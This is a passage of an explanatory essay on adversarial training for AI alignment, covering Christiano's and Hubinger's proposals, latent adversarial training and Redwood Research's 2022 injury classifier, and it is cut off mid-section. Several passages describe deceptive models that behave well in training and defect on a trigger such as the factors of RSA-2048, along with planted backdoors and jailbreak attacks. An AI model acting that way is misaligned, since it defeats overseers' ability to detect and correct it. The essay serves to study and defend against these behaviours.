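# Adversarial training as an alignment technique: worst-case performance and Redwood Research's 2022 injury classifier

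## Why is good average performance not enough, and how did Christiano propose to do better?

Adversarial training is a way of making machine learning systems more reliable. An adversary, which may be a person, a program or another model, searches for inputs on which a model fails. The developers train the model on those inputs, and then the adversary tries again, usually for several rounds. The method developed in research on image classifiers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed it as one way to ensure that a powerful AI system never fails catastrophically. Evan Hubinger developed a "relaxed" form of it, and the nonprofit Redwood Research tested the ordinary form on a language model in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022).

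Adversarial training aims to improve worst-case performance, which is how well a model does on the input it handles worst, however rare that input is. Machine learning developers normally train a system on one set of data and test it on another, but this reveals average-case performance, as DeepMind (2019) noted. Average-case performance is how well the model does on typical inputs from its training distribution, the pool that supplied its training examples.

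### One failure in a million

Suppose a model fails at random once in every million actions, and its users have it take a billion. It will be right about 99.9999% of the time but still fail about 1,000 times. The chance that it never fails is (1 − 10⁻⁶) raised to the power 10⁹, or about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. This average performance is good enough if the failures are typing errors, but not if each one is a disaster. To bring the chance of any failure below 1%, the developers would need a failure rate of about 10⁻¹¹, a hundred thousand times lower. To establish that rate with 95% confidence by ordinary testing, they would need about 300 billion test actions in a row without a failure.

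Language models already operate at this scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information among billions of requests. They estimated, for each test query, the probability that it produces a given bad behaviour, and found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. Such a forecast warns developers of a failure, but they still have to remove it.

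Real failures also tend to cluster on particular inputs, so a random sample can miss them while a determined search finds them. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million samples. Yet most axes of the boundary it had learned were in the wrong place, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres themselves. A language model's failures can similarly depend on wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment with 25 rewrites of harmful queries, in which small changes that kept the meaning shifted the chance of a harmful answer so much that an estimate for one phrasing was a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

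### When the average is enough

Good average performance is enough for many useful systems, and Christiano later defined precisely when. In *Low stakes alignment*, he called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Developers can then keep using the model while they collect its mistakes and retrain it. Even when the inputs change, the model adapts before its mistakes add up to serious damage.

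Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before the developers can retrain it on the latest data, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is a total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned model, of order ρk√T. Over a billion decisions √T is about 32,000, so the average loss per decision falls to roughly ρk/32,000. For a spam filter this is a fine guarantee. It is an empty one where a single decision could cost everything, since ρ is then as large as the whole value at stake. (The bound is also a theorem only for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. For neural networks Christiano argues for it by analogy.)

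Daniel Ziegler, who worked on Redwood's experiment, credited Christiano with splitting alignment roughly into two problems in the podcast interview AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). In the low-stakes problem, the hard part is oversight, which means giving the model a training signal that correctly distinguishes good decisions from bad ones. Low-stakes settings can still be dangerous, in Christiano's view, because a situation can also deteriorate in thousands of small steps that no human understands. The high-stakes problem is reliability, which means avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment while still doing the task well on average. Adversarial training is a proposal for the high-stakes problem.

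### From altered pixels to any input at all

An adversarial example, in the original sense, is an image that looks ordinary to people but that a classifier gets badly wrong. Such images are easy to make. Training involves calculating how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error, and the same calculation, applied to the pixels, shows how to adjust the image to increase the error. The change needed can be too small for anyone to notice.

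Aleksander Madry and colleagues turned the defence into a formal objective, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains in words. In symbols it is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The adversary chooses δ, a change to the image of size at most ε, to maximize the loss, and the developers choose θ to minimize that worst-case loss, averaged over the data. In practice the adversary changes the image in small steps that raise the loss, bringing it back within the permitted range after each step. A classifier of handwritten digits that Madry's group trained this way resisted such attacks well until the permitted change was large enough to alter the digit, for instance by erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7.

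For a ban on catastrophe this objective is too narrow. It still averages over x, and it covers only the near neighbourhood of images already in the data. What the developers want is closer to this:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ], subject to C(x, M(x)) = 0 for every x in X

where M(x) is the model's output on x, C is a check that returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and X contains every input that could arise. An input that leads to catastrophe need not resemble anything in the training data, so an adversary confined to small changes could search forever and miss it. The adversary needs unrestricted adversarial examples: any input that causes the failure in question.

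Lifting the restriction makes it harder to establish the correct output. A picture of a cat with a few altered pixels is still a picture of a cat, so the correct answer is already known. But for a newly invented input, somebody must decide what counts as an acceptable output. One commenter on the 2024 essay made this a main objection to adversarial training as a safety method, since human judgement is slow, expensive and open to manipulation.

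Christiano had faced the same requirement in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), where he defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. He assumed an oracle that can label any record of a model's observations and actions as catastrophic or not. The oracle should do so only if the model made a terrible decision and the situation was one it could fairly have met. With unlimited calls to the oracle the problem is easy:

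1. Run the model in every possible environment.
2. If any run ends in catastrophe, add that run to the training data with a penalty, and go back to step 1.
3. When no catastrophe remains, deploy.

Step 1 is infeasible in practice because the number of environments grows exponentially. Christiano therefore replaced it with a game in which an adversary plays the environment and earns a reward whenever it causes a catastrophe. The model trains on each game it loses, and it is deployed only after the adversary has lost a fixed number of games in a row. The hope is that an adversary this good would have found any catastrophe the real world could cause.

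The set-up assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah showed in *Alignment Newsletter #43* (2019) that this assumption can fail. If the environment can do anything computable and the oracle evaluates only outcomes, then some environment produces the bad outcome no matter how the model acts. To avoid this, either the environment must be limited or the oracle must evaluate the model's decisions as well as their results.

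### Christiano's 2018 proposal

Christiano published "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance" on 1 February 2018. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, reposted it in January 2019, after he had written an updated version, "Worst-case guarantees". He called the difficulty of optimizing worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that it might be impossible to align systems built with existing machine learning methods. He narrowed the problem in two ways.

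Christiano focused on malign failures, in which a model keeps behaving competently but towards a harmful end that nobody intended. He distinguished these from benign failures, in which a model performs poorly or erratically because it can't handle a situation. Benign failures can be serious when much is at stake, as human incompetence can, but he thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them all. He thought malign failures were rarer and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case. He admitted that the line between the two can blur. If a system guesses at a person's preferences and then searches every strategy for the one that best satisfies the guess, a slight error in the guess can make that powerful search work against the person. He hoped that aiming for corrigible systems, which accept correction from people, would keep the distinction clearer, but he called that hope highly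 speculative.

He also assumed a strong overseer, the person or system that judges whether an output is acceptable. If the overseer is considerably smarter than the model, it can plausibly recognise a malign failure. The concrete goal is then to find a model that never gives an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad. Christiano suspected that earlier pessimism about reliability came from picturing models much smarter than their overseers. The overseer would get its strength from amplification, in which a person consults many copies of a model, or a model consults copies of itself, to do tasks that none could do alone. OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* presents a version of this as a source of training signals for tasks too complicated for a human to perform or judge. Amplification would also strengthen the adversary, and *AI alignment 2018 2019 review* observes that the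 adversary should be more capable than the model it attacks.

This approach seems circular, because the amplified overseer is itself a product of training and so is good only on average. Christiano addressed this problem in a 2018 discussion of his research agenda. One of the overseer's tasks would be to find an input on which the new model behaves malignly, if any exists. An overseer that does this task well on average will usually find such an input, so nobody has to guarantee the overseer's own worst-case performance. A commenter replied that an overseer might do well across most models and still miss the flaws of the current one. Christiano proposed asking the overseer about the current model repeatedly, until this question makes up about half of its work. An overseer that failed at it could then no longer have a good average. This answer seems right if the overseer can do the task, but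 Christiano said that the literal instruction to find a malign input would not work as it stands.

### Adversarial training, and the failures nobody finds

The post discusses adversarial training, verification and transparency. Christiano wrote that however hard developers test with adversarial training, there will probably be failures their adversary did not notice. Suppose that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. If an adversary can use a trillion seconds of computing time on each failure, spread over many machines, it will reach about the fortieth, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. Doubling that time lets it find one more. The world outside is far more complex than any training procedure, and if it amounts to a search a thousand times larger, it will turn up about ten failures that the adversary missed. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes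 that users might also deliberately look for catastrophic inputs, with more resources than the developers' testers had.

The exponential is an assumption, and so is the idea that each failure has to be found separately. If training on the first forty failures teaches the model something general, the next ten may disappear before anyone finds them. Still, nobody could count on that, and Christiano concluded that the adversary needs an easier job. Developers could use interpretability tools to point it towards likely failures, or reward it for getting the model to think in a way that looks as if it would lead to catastrophe in other situations. They could let it alter some of the model's internal computation directly, within limits, since an adversary with full control could trivially cause a catastrophe. They could also simplify the model's inputs to make them easier to fake, or strengthen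 the adversary through amplification.

Shah accepted that an adversary with enough extra help might find every important failure, but he objected that the developers couldn't know it had. The adversary would find nothing whether the model had no failures left or one well-hidden failure. Christiano replied to Shah's other points under the post, but not to this one. He came closest to answering it in the research-agenda discussion, where he suggested freezing a model that seems sound and then running the search on it for much longer. By the post's own arithmetic, this raises confidence only slowly.

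### Verification as a more generous search

Verification aims to prove that no input makes the system behave badly. Christiano thought that proving anything about a large network was extremely hard, and that nobody knew how to specify what to prove. He suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification, or building up from a trusted first step of amplification, but found neither satisfactory alone.

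His more original suggestion treats verification as a kind of adversarial training. The adversary looks for a bad input in X. The crudest certificate that none exists is a list of every input in X, each marked as fine, and this list is exponentially long. Christiano's suggestion is to let the adversary choose from a larger set X′ that contains X. If X′ contains no bad input, neither does X. With a well-chosen X′, both the search and the certificate can be far shorter.

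Suppose a small network copies its input into two units, u and v, and outputs u − v, and an output above 0.5 counts as a failure. No real input causes a failure, because u and v always match. But an adversary that can set u and v separately, anywhere between 0 and 1, can cause one by choosing u = 1 and v = 0. Developers who use this approach must therefore train a model with enough margin to pass a test that is harsher than real inputs require. In return, they may not need a formal specification, provided they can extend their catastrophe check to cover impossible cases like this one. Shah wrote that he did not understand the specific method Christiano had in mind.

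Shah thought the lack of a usable specification seemed to rule out verification unless it was combined with other methods. Using the overseer as the specification would take a great deal of computation, because most verification techniques assume unlimited fast access to the specification. Christiano answered that a specification somewhat slower than the model should only somewhat increase the computation needed. Shah was more worried about the number of queries, which he expected to exceed the number needed for training by orders of magnitude, and by more in complex environments. Christiano doubted that this holds in general, because the property to verify may be easy even when the task the model is learning uses nearly all of its capacity. For example, even a random network has the property of not plotting against anyone. Shah agreed that the amount of computation was no clear obstacle,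 so verification remained possible in principle, but there was not yet a method for it.

### What a malign failure has to leave behind

Transparency is the ability to understand what a model is computing by looking inside it. Christiano's argument for it is based on how models acquire skill. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, improves only the parts of a network that affect its performance on the training data, so a part that does nothing in training never becomes good at anything. A malign failure requires competence, so it must rely on parts that were active in training, under conditions that happened to keep them harmless. In some sense, the model must have been checking for those conditions throughout training. Inspectors could therefore study the model on its training data, without having to imagine every situation it might meet.

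Shah read this as assuming that models do not generalise beyond their training data, an assumption he had some sympathy with but would not rely on. Christiano replied that he meant something weaker: a model may well behave intelligently on new inputs, but the parts that make it intelligent must have contributed to its behaviour in training, because only training could have made them intelligent. Shah accepted the clarification. The weaker claim is plausible, and it suggests that inspectors could look for danger in the parts of the model used in training. But they may not recognise it, because planning that serves a good end in training and a bad one later may look the same on the training data, apart from one small check of the circumstances.

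Shah also complained that transparency improves safety without guaranteeing it, since some failures may be incomprehensible to the people looking for them. Christiano made this point more sharply in his own post, warning that developers who repeatedly train away every failure they can see may remove only the ones they can understand. He advised any team with doubts about its methods to treat a single visible catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

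### Yudkowsky's squiggles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted the starting point. In the 2018 discussion, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes at length, he predicted that gradient descent would always leave "weird squiggles" in what a model learns, meaning inputs that look typical but break the intended behaviour, and that no realistic amount of extra computing would remove them. He also expected a powerful system to run into them by itself, because pursuing any goal hard produces unusual situations.

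Christiano replied that developers would train on exactly those unusual situations as they came up. For adversarial examples, he predicted that classifying every altered image correctly would take a bigger model and more data than classifying most of them correctly, but that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work.

Later evidence is mixed. Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained image classifiers adversarially, then attacked them with larger image changes than those used in training. The attacks that fooled the classifiers also changed what human viewers saw, while random changes of the same size did not. The essay takes this as a tentative sign in Christiano's favour. However, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that superhuman systems such as the game-playing program AlphaZero remain highly vulnerable to attack, and warns that worst-case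 robustness may continue to lag behind average ability. The image results also cover only changes of limited size, which is the easier version of the problem.

Christiano's main hope, though, did not require removing every squiggle. He feared failures in which a model breaks the process that would have corrected it. A model can avoid these by keeping a wide margin and refusing anything that comes near irreversible harm, without matching a complicated boundary exactly, if such caution has few drawbacks and developers can train for it. A commenter objected that an AI system doing something as large as helping to prevent nuclear war cannot treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate task, since many small decisions, all wrong in the same way, add up to one. Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano limited his claim to what he regarded as alignment failures and did not promise the best possible decisions.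 He also gave rough odds for his wider dispute with Yudkowsky. He was arguing for a better than one-in-three chance that alignment is the kind of task whose solutions keep working as AI grows more capable, and he took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% sure that it is not.

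## Can an adversary flag a failure that it cannot construct?

An adversary may know exactly what would make a model fail and still be unable to produce it. Christiano's example, in "Worst-case guarantees" (January 2019), uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has a practical way to find these primes, but a model that was shown them could recognise them with a single multiplication. Suppose that a model behaves well until it sees the primes and then behaves badly. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still find no input that sets off the bad behaviour, because it would first have to factor RSA-2048. Training would therefore never correct the flaw, and if somebody published the factors years later, the deployed model could come across them.

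The factors of RSA-2048 are still unpublished. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a tracking website, listed it as unbroken on 1 December 2026. The public record is an 896-bit number, which Weis factored in September with Anthropic's model Claude (*RSA-896*, 2026). By the site's estimate, RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than that number. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, noted that 2048-bit keys remain secure. According to a Financial Times story relayed in Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have since found other cryptographic weaknesses, but these did not break RSA-2048 either.

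Hubinger later suggested other triggers, such as the year 2030 or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was an even harder case for an adversary. Everyone knows that RSA-2048 has factors, but in 2019 nobody could show that a proof of the hypothesis existed. A mathematician working with Claude announced one on 20 November 2026, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts. A model from 2019 with this trigger would have passed every test for seven years.

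### Describing a situation instead of producing it

In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary may submit a pseudo-input, which is a description of a situation, instead of an actual input. Christiano proposed this to make the adversary's job easier. Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a post based on research he did at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor.

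Acceptability is a minimum standard that a model must meet on every input, and Christiano set two conditions on it. People must be able to be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Always meeting the standard must also not make a hard task much harder. A model can make honest mistakes, or do nothing useful, and still be acceptable. Hubinger's candidates for the standard include corrigibility, honesty towards the overseer and myopia, which roughly means optimizing only for the immediate step.

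Christiano's two conditions on pseudo-inputs conflict. It must be easy enough for the model to avoid unacceptable behavior on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input that leads to unacceptable behavior, if one exists. Allowing more kinds of description makes the second condition easier to meet but the first harder. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a fair description, since a sound model will behave acceptably on it. A description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is unfair because it already specifies the failure, so no model could pass.

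### Hubinger's penalty

In Hubinger's first version, an amplified copy of the model M does all the work. In the simplest case, this amplified copy is a person who can consult M.

1. The amplified model proposes a pseudo-input, α, on which M seems particularly likely to act unacceptably.
2. It judges whether M is unacceptable on α, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no.
3. That answer is M's penalty in training.

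A yes-or-no answer gives a freak situation the same weight as an everyday one, and somebody still has to keep out unfair descriptions. Hubinger therefore replaced the answer with two probabilities, which the amplified model also estimates:

penalty = P(α holds in deployment) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given that α holds)

An unfair description now does little harm, because the situation it describes is very unlikely to arise. (Probabilities of mathematical statements are not always well defined. To get the conditional one, Hubinger suggested asking for the break-even price of a contract that pays $1 if α holds and M misbehaves, with a full refund if α does not hold.)

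Suppose the overseer estimates a 0.001 chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear during deployment. It has also found something inside M that may check for them, so it estimates a 0.5 chance that M would misbehave if they appeared. The overseer can then calculate a penalty of 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 without anyone having to factor RSA-2048.

If the estimates are right, this product is a lower bound on the true risk, because it leaves out every failure that happens when α does not hold:

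P(unacceptable) = P(α and unacceptable) + P(not α and unacceptable) ≥ P(α) × P(unacceptable | α)

If M also has a 0.002 chance of misbehaving when the factors never appear, the total risk is 0.0005 + 0.999 × 0.002, or about 0.0025, which is five times the penalty.

Hubinger approximated the true risk by the largest such product over all permitted descriptions. He wrote that this is exact only if some pseudo-input holds in precisely the cases where M is unacceptable. A commenter pointed out that the pseudo-input has to hold in every case where M fails, but may hold in other cases too. Even "any input at all" qualifies. Its probability is 1, so the product equals the whole risk, but this description doesn't help the overseer estimate that risk. Christiano had called building a good adversary the most fundamental obstacle, and Hubinger acknowledged that his version moves much of that difficulty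 into the probability estimates.

### What a clean training record is worth

A simpler plan is to reward acceptable behaviour in ordinary training and trust a model with a clean record. Hubinger calculated how far that gets if failures are random. Suppose that M behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability p at every step, in training and in deployment, and that the steps are independent. Start by treating all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A run of n acceptable training steps has probability pⁿ, so after seeing one, the probability density of p is (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance that all m deployment steps are acceptable is then

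∫₀¹ (n + 1)pⁿ · pᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(m + n + 1)

and the chance of at least one failure is m/(m + n + 1). With a long training run, this comes to about 0.1% if deployment is a thousandth as long as training (m = n/1000), 50% if it is equally long (m = n), and 91% if it is ten times as long (m = 10n).

Hubinger described the uniform prior as conservative, but he also thought it hard to keep deployment much shorter than training. Continuing to train during deployment does not solve this, because the model will still take some actions whose damage nobody can undo. It helps far more if a single failure is survivable. When the risk of one failure is 0.1%, Hubinger's approximations give a risk of about one in a million for two failures, and a lower risk if the two must happen in a row to be disastrous.

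### Models that wait for a signal

The calculation assumes that training and deployment look alike to the model. This matters most for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Such a model has reason to look for signs that training is over, and Hubinger called acting on one of these signs conditional defection. The safest sign for the model is one that is easier to check than to produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

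If the model has no sign that it is in deployment, it can still defect at random. Suppose that it behaves well at each step with probability p, and that it succeeds if it survives n training steps and then defects at least once in m deployment steps. Its best choice of p maximises pⁿ(1 − pᵐ), which gives pᵐ = n/(m + n). If it survives training, the chance that it defects in deployment is therefore m/(m + n), almost the same as for a model that fails by accident and had no failures in training. So hiding every difference between training and deployment would make a deceptive model about as dangerous as an accident-prone one, except that it could do more damage by saving its defections for the inputs that matter most.

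Hubinger's other hard cases are subtler. A model may run its own learning or search process, and a guarantee about the model may not cover the policies this process finds. A model may also be harmless only because it has not reasoned for long enough or lacks some fact, and may become deceptive once that changes. Finally, a model might learn its own version of the acceptability standard and use it to predict which violations the overseer would miss.

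### Why everything rests on transparency

The overseer in this scheme is an amplified version of M, the model it oversees, so if M is misbehaving, the overseer may not be trustworthy either. Hubinger called this the recursion problem. He proposed keeping people involved, at least early on, and building the overseer from an older version of M that the developers already trust. Suppose a model needs at least r training steps before it can deceive an overseer built from an earlier version of itself. The developers can then check the model just before r steps have passed. If they find unacceptable behaviour, they can locate the version in which it began by repeatedly halving the range of versions, which takes about ten checks for a thousand versions, and retrain from the version before it.

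The oversight problem remains even if the overseer is trustworthy, because the overseer still has to turn an unacceptable model M into an acceptable one. When it estimates that a risk is below some limit, the real risk must be below that limit. For every dangerous model, there must be a pseudo-input that the adversary can find and that would convince the overseer of the danger. There must also be a safe model that training can find without too much difficulty and that the overseer can confidently recognise as safe.

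Hubinger's overseer starts out uncertain about a model and stays uncertain about any part it cannot understand. This makes dangerous models easier to catch, because the overseer penalises a model for any moderately plausible way of failing. But it also penalises safe models that it cannot understand. To pass, a model must be safe and transparent enough for the overseer to see that it is safe, without losing much performance. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition. He thought the proposal should mostly work if some method can make models that transparent, and that it has little chance otherwise. The overseer would have to understand the model better than the model understands itself. He suggested inspecting trained models, rewarding transparency during training and designing architectures that are easier to interpret.

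One of his ideas was to separate a model into a picture of the world, a search procedure and an objective, so that the overseer could check the objective directly. Shah was somewhat sceptical, because he guessed that many forms of intelligence do not divide up so neatly. Commenters discussing the RSA example raised a more basic difficulty. A model's check for the factors could be thoroughly scrambled, and telling whether two circuits compute the same thing generally takes a lot of computation. This objection seems serious if a model hides the check deliberately, but it has less force if the check came from ordinary training, which has no obvious tendency to scramble it.

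Another commenter worried that any use of the acceptability signal in training might teach a model to deceive. If training would otherwise produce a misaligned model, penalising visible misbehaviour might produce one that only appears acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the signal has to work only until the model becomes deceptive. Before then, the model is not actively trying to trick the overseer, and the danger is that training overfits to the signal, which he thought was solvable. He hoped to use the signal to enforce some easily verified property that rules out deception, such as myopia. His reply depends heavily on timing, because it does not protect against a model that becomes deceptive between two checks.

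### Attacking activations instead of inputs

A commenter on the RSA example suggested, as Christiano did, letting the adversary alter the model's internals. If a model contains the rule "if RSA-2048 is factored, misbehave", a small change turns it into "misbehave". But this method might also flag a harmless model, such as one with a circuit for predicting what a misaligned opponent would do.

Latent adversarial training does something close to this. The adversary changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Let f be the part of the model that turns an input x into activations, and g the part that turns those into an output. The objective is

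min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Madry's objective for images adds δ to the input x, while latent adversarial training adds it to the activations f(x). Some of the resulting activations could not come from any real input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argued in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that this freedom lets the method reach failures that developers have not identified. In Hubinger's terms, δ acts as a pseudo-input. It can put the model into roughly the state that the factors of RSA-2048 would produce, without anyone knowing the factors.

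Casper and colleagues planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a chosen error, in several models and then trained the models further on clean data. On images, attacking activations improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness 68% more than attacking inputs did, both for 18 kinds of attack absent from training and for trojans triggered by a patch on the image. For trojans triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. On the data Redwood had collected for its injury classifier, the advantage was 1.1% against attacks written by people and 1.0% against trojans, so the method barely helped on the task closest to this subject. The team chose which layer to attack by trying several and keeping the best, which developers could not do for a failure they knew nothing about. In some configurations, both kinds of adversarial training made a language model more susceptible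 to its trojan.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific goal. It looks for the change to the activations that makes a chosen harmful answer ỹ most likely, and the model learns to give the harmless answer y anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) puts both aims into one objective:

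min over θ of max over δ of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ]

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on Meta's Llama3-8B, in combination with attacks on its word embeddings. In one test, the attacker used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer. The attack's success rate fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, compared with 13.5% after ordinary refusal training. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On the older Llama2-7B, the method matched or beat a strong defence based on adversarial text on all but one measure, and it used over 700 times fewer passes through the model. Working by hand, the researchers could still find prompts that broke their Llama3 model.

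Sheshadri and colleagues also removed planted backdoors without knowing the trigger, and suggested that this solves the problem of Anthropic's "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a particular year appears in the prompt. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the RSA case. But they still needed at least a vague description of the bad behaviour to give the adversary a target. If a model became deceptive by itself, developers might not know what to look for.

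Newer versions need less data or computing power. Earlier work used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 harmless ones. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mention harms, in the hope that a model with a stable good character will also refuse harms it was never trained on. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), which uses a version of this approach, the adversary pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement about itself. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) saves computation by generating attacks on a reduced model that keeps only the most important neurons.

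All this work implements the relaxed adversary in Hubinger's scheme but leaves out most of the overseer. The researchers fix the correct answers in advance, so nobody has to judge a new situation. They also don't estimate how likely a given internal state is to occur in deployment. Instead, they limit the size of the change to ε, which is a poor substitute because some small changes may never occur and some large ones may be common.

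### Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) instead studies how to estimate the probability P(C(M(x)) = 1), where M is the model, x is an input from a known distribution, and C is a formal test of the output. Ordinary sampling doesn't work for very rare failures, because a sample with no failures cannot distinguish a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The experiments use a very simple stand-in for catastrophe, in which the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token.

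Hubinger had considered asking for this probability directly, without an adversary. He saw value in keeping the adversary because it gives the overseer useful information about where to look, and because developers can train it separately on how large a risk it finds.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by splitting a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, if one input in ten reaches a certain score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on for eight levels, the final probability is 10⁻⁸. Each level needs only a modest number of samples. Every failure has to pass through every level, so the product is exact if the estimate at each level is right. Hubinger's penalty is also a product of conditional probabilities, but it misses any failure outside the adversary's description. The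 paper also identifies a weakness in estimates that treat a model's activations as independent once they have been made uncorrelated. These estimates mostly overstate the probability of rare events, which is safer than understating it.

The level-by-level method would fail if the trigger were the factors of RSA-2048 and the score depended only on the model's output. The model's check rejects every wrong pair of numbers in the same way, so no wrong pair would score as close to the trigger, and the method would have no intermediate levels to work through. Estimating the risk from such a trigger requires understanding how the check works.

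The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ultimately wants to describe the algorithms inside a model while it trains, flag deceptive alignment and train against those flags. That would supply the probability estimates in Hubinger's penalty and much of the transparency. ARC says it would still need several things, including a mathematically defined score for how good an output is and a way to handle real input distributions, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, which are known only through large numbers of examples. It also lists, as optional, a way to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. Training against the flags would also face the objection put to Hubinger in 2019, because a model could learn to avoid the flags while remaining deceptive.

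## What did Redwood build, and how reliable was it?

Redwood Research began its test of ordinary adversarial training in August 2021, after Christiano suggested the project. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) wrote that the team aimed to modify a fiction-writing language model so that it never continued a story by describing someone getting injured. The change was supposed to leave quality almost intact, so that readers comparing text from the two models would prefer the modified model's about half the time.

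Shlegeris was unsure how literally to take "never". He suggested aiming for a failure rate so low that the team would have to do something new to reach it. The first goal was a system for which nobody could find a story opening that had a noticeable chance of leading to an injury.

Redwood used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes. Shlegeris expected that developers of a powerful AI system might have a slow but trustworthy way to check whether an output is disastrous, such as asking a person or an amplified overseer, but would be unable to check everything the system did this way. They would need a faster substitute, which could reject some harmless outputs but must never pass a dangerous one. Redwood used human readers as the slow check and a classifier as the substitute. Ziegler told AXRP that using people made the task more realistic, because nobody can write a formal specification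 of most real catastrophes. Researchers with an automatic check might also rely on running it far more often than would be possible in practice.

Redwood told the people labelling the stories to count any new injury to a living person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Damage to robots and skeletons did not count, so labellers had to ask how to treat vampires and the Terminator. An implied injury was enough. In September 2021, an early classifier passed a story in which the narrator shoots at a man and the next sentence is "It had the effect that you'd expect." Shlegeris at first planned to excuse failures in which the generator did not seem to understand that anyone was hurt, but the published results include them as failures.

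### The generator and the filter

The generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which Redwood trained further on fan fiction. The classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a model for analysing text, with 304 million parameters. It gave each completion a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning that an injury was more likely. The system worked as follows:

1. Take three sentences from a story as the prompt.
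2. Have the generator write one more sentence, the completion.
3. Score the completion. If the score is above the threshold, discard it and go back to step 2.
4. Output the first completion that passes, or nothing after 100 rejections.

Redwood mistakenly trained the generator on only the first part of its alphabetically sorted archive, which was mostly fiction about the teenage spy Alex Rider. When a character in a prompt was asked for his name, the model answered "Alex" about 70% of the time. Ziegler acknowledged that the tests may therefore cover a narrow range of injuries. A weaker generator may also have made it easier to filter the text without lowering its quality.

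Redwood had planned a second stage, in which it would train the generator to write safe sentences without a filter, using the classifier's score as a reward. In the May 2022 blog post announcing its results, the team said it dropped this stage because the main benefit would have been to save computation when running the system. It reasoned that ordinary reinforcement learning could probably make the generator about 99.9% reliable, so the filter would rarely require a second attempt, and that the classifier could share most of the generator's computation. The team estimated that filtering would then add only about 0.1% to the computation. It never built this combined system, and later wrote that it no longer fully stood by this reasoning.

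### Three rounds of attack

Redwood trained the baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt with its completion. Injuries are rare in randomly chosen snippets, so Redwood looked for snippets likely to contain them, for instance by searching for the word "sliced" near a weapon and away from food. This raised the share of injurious snippets to 10%. Labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and Redwood treated "Unsure" as injurious in training.

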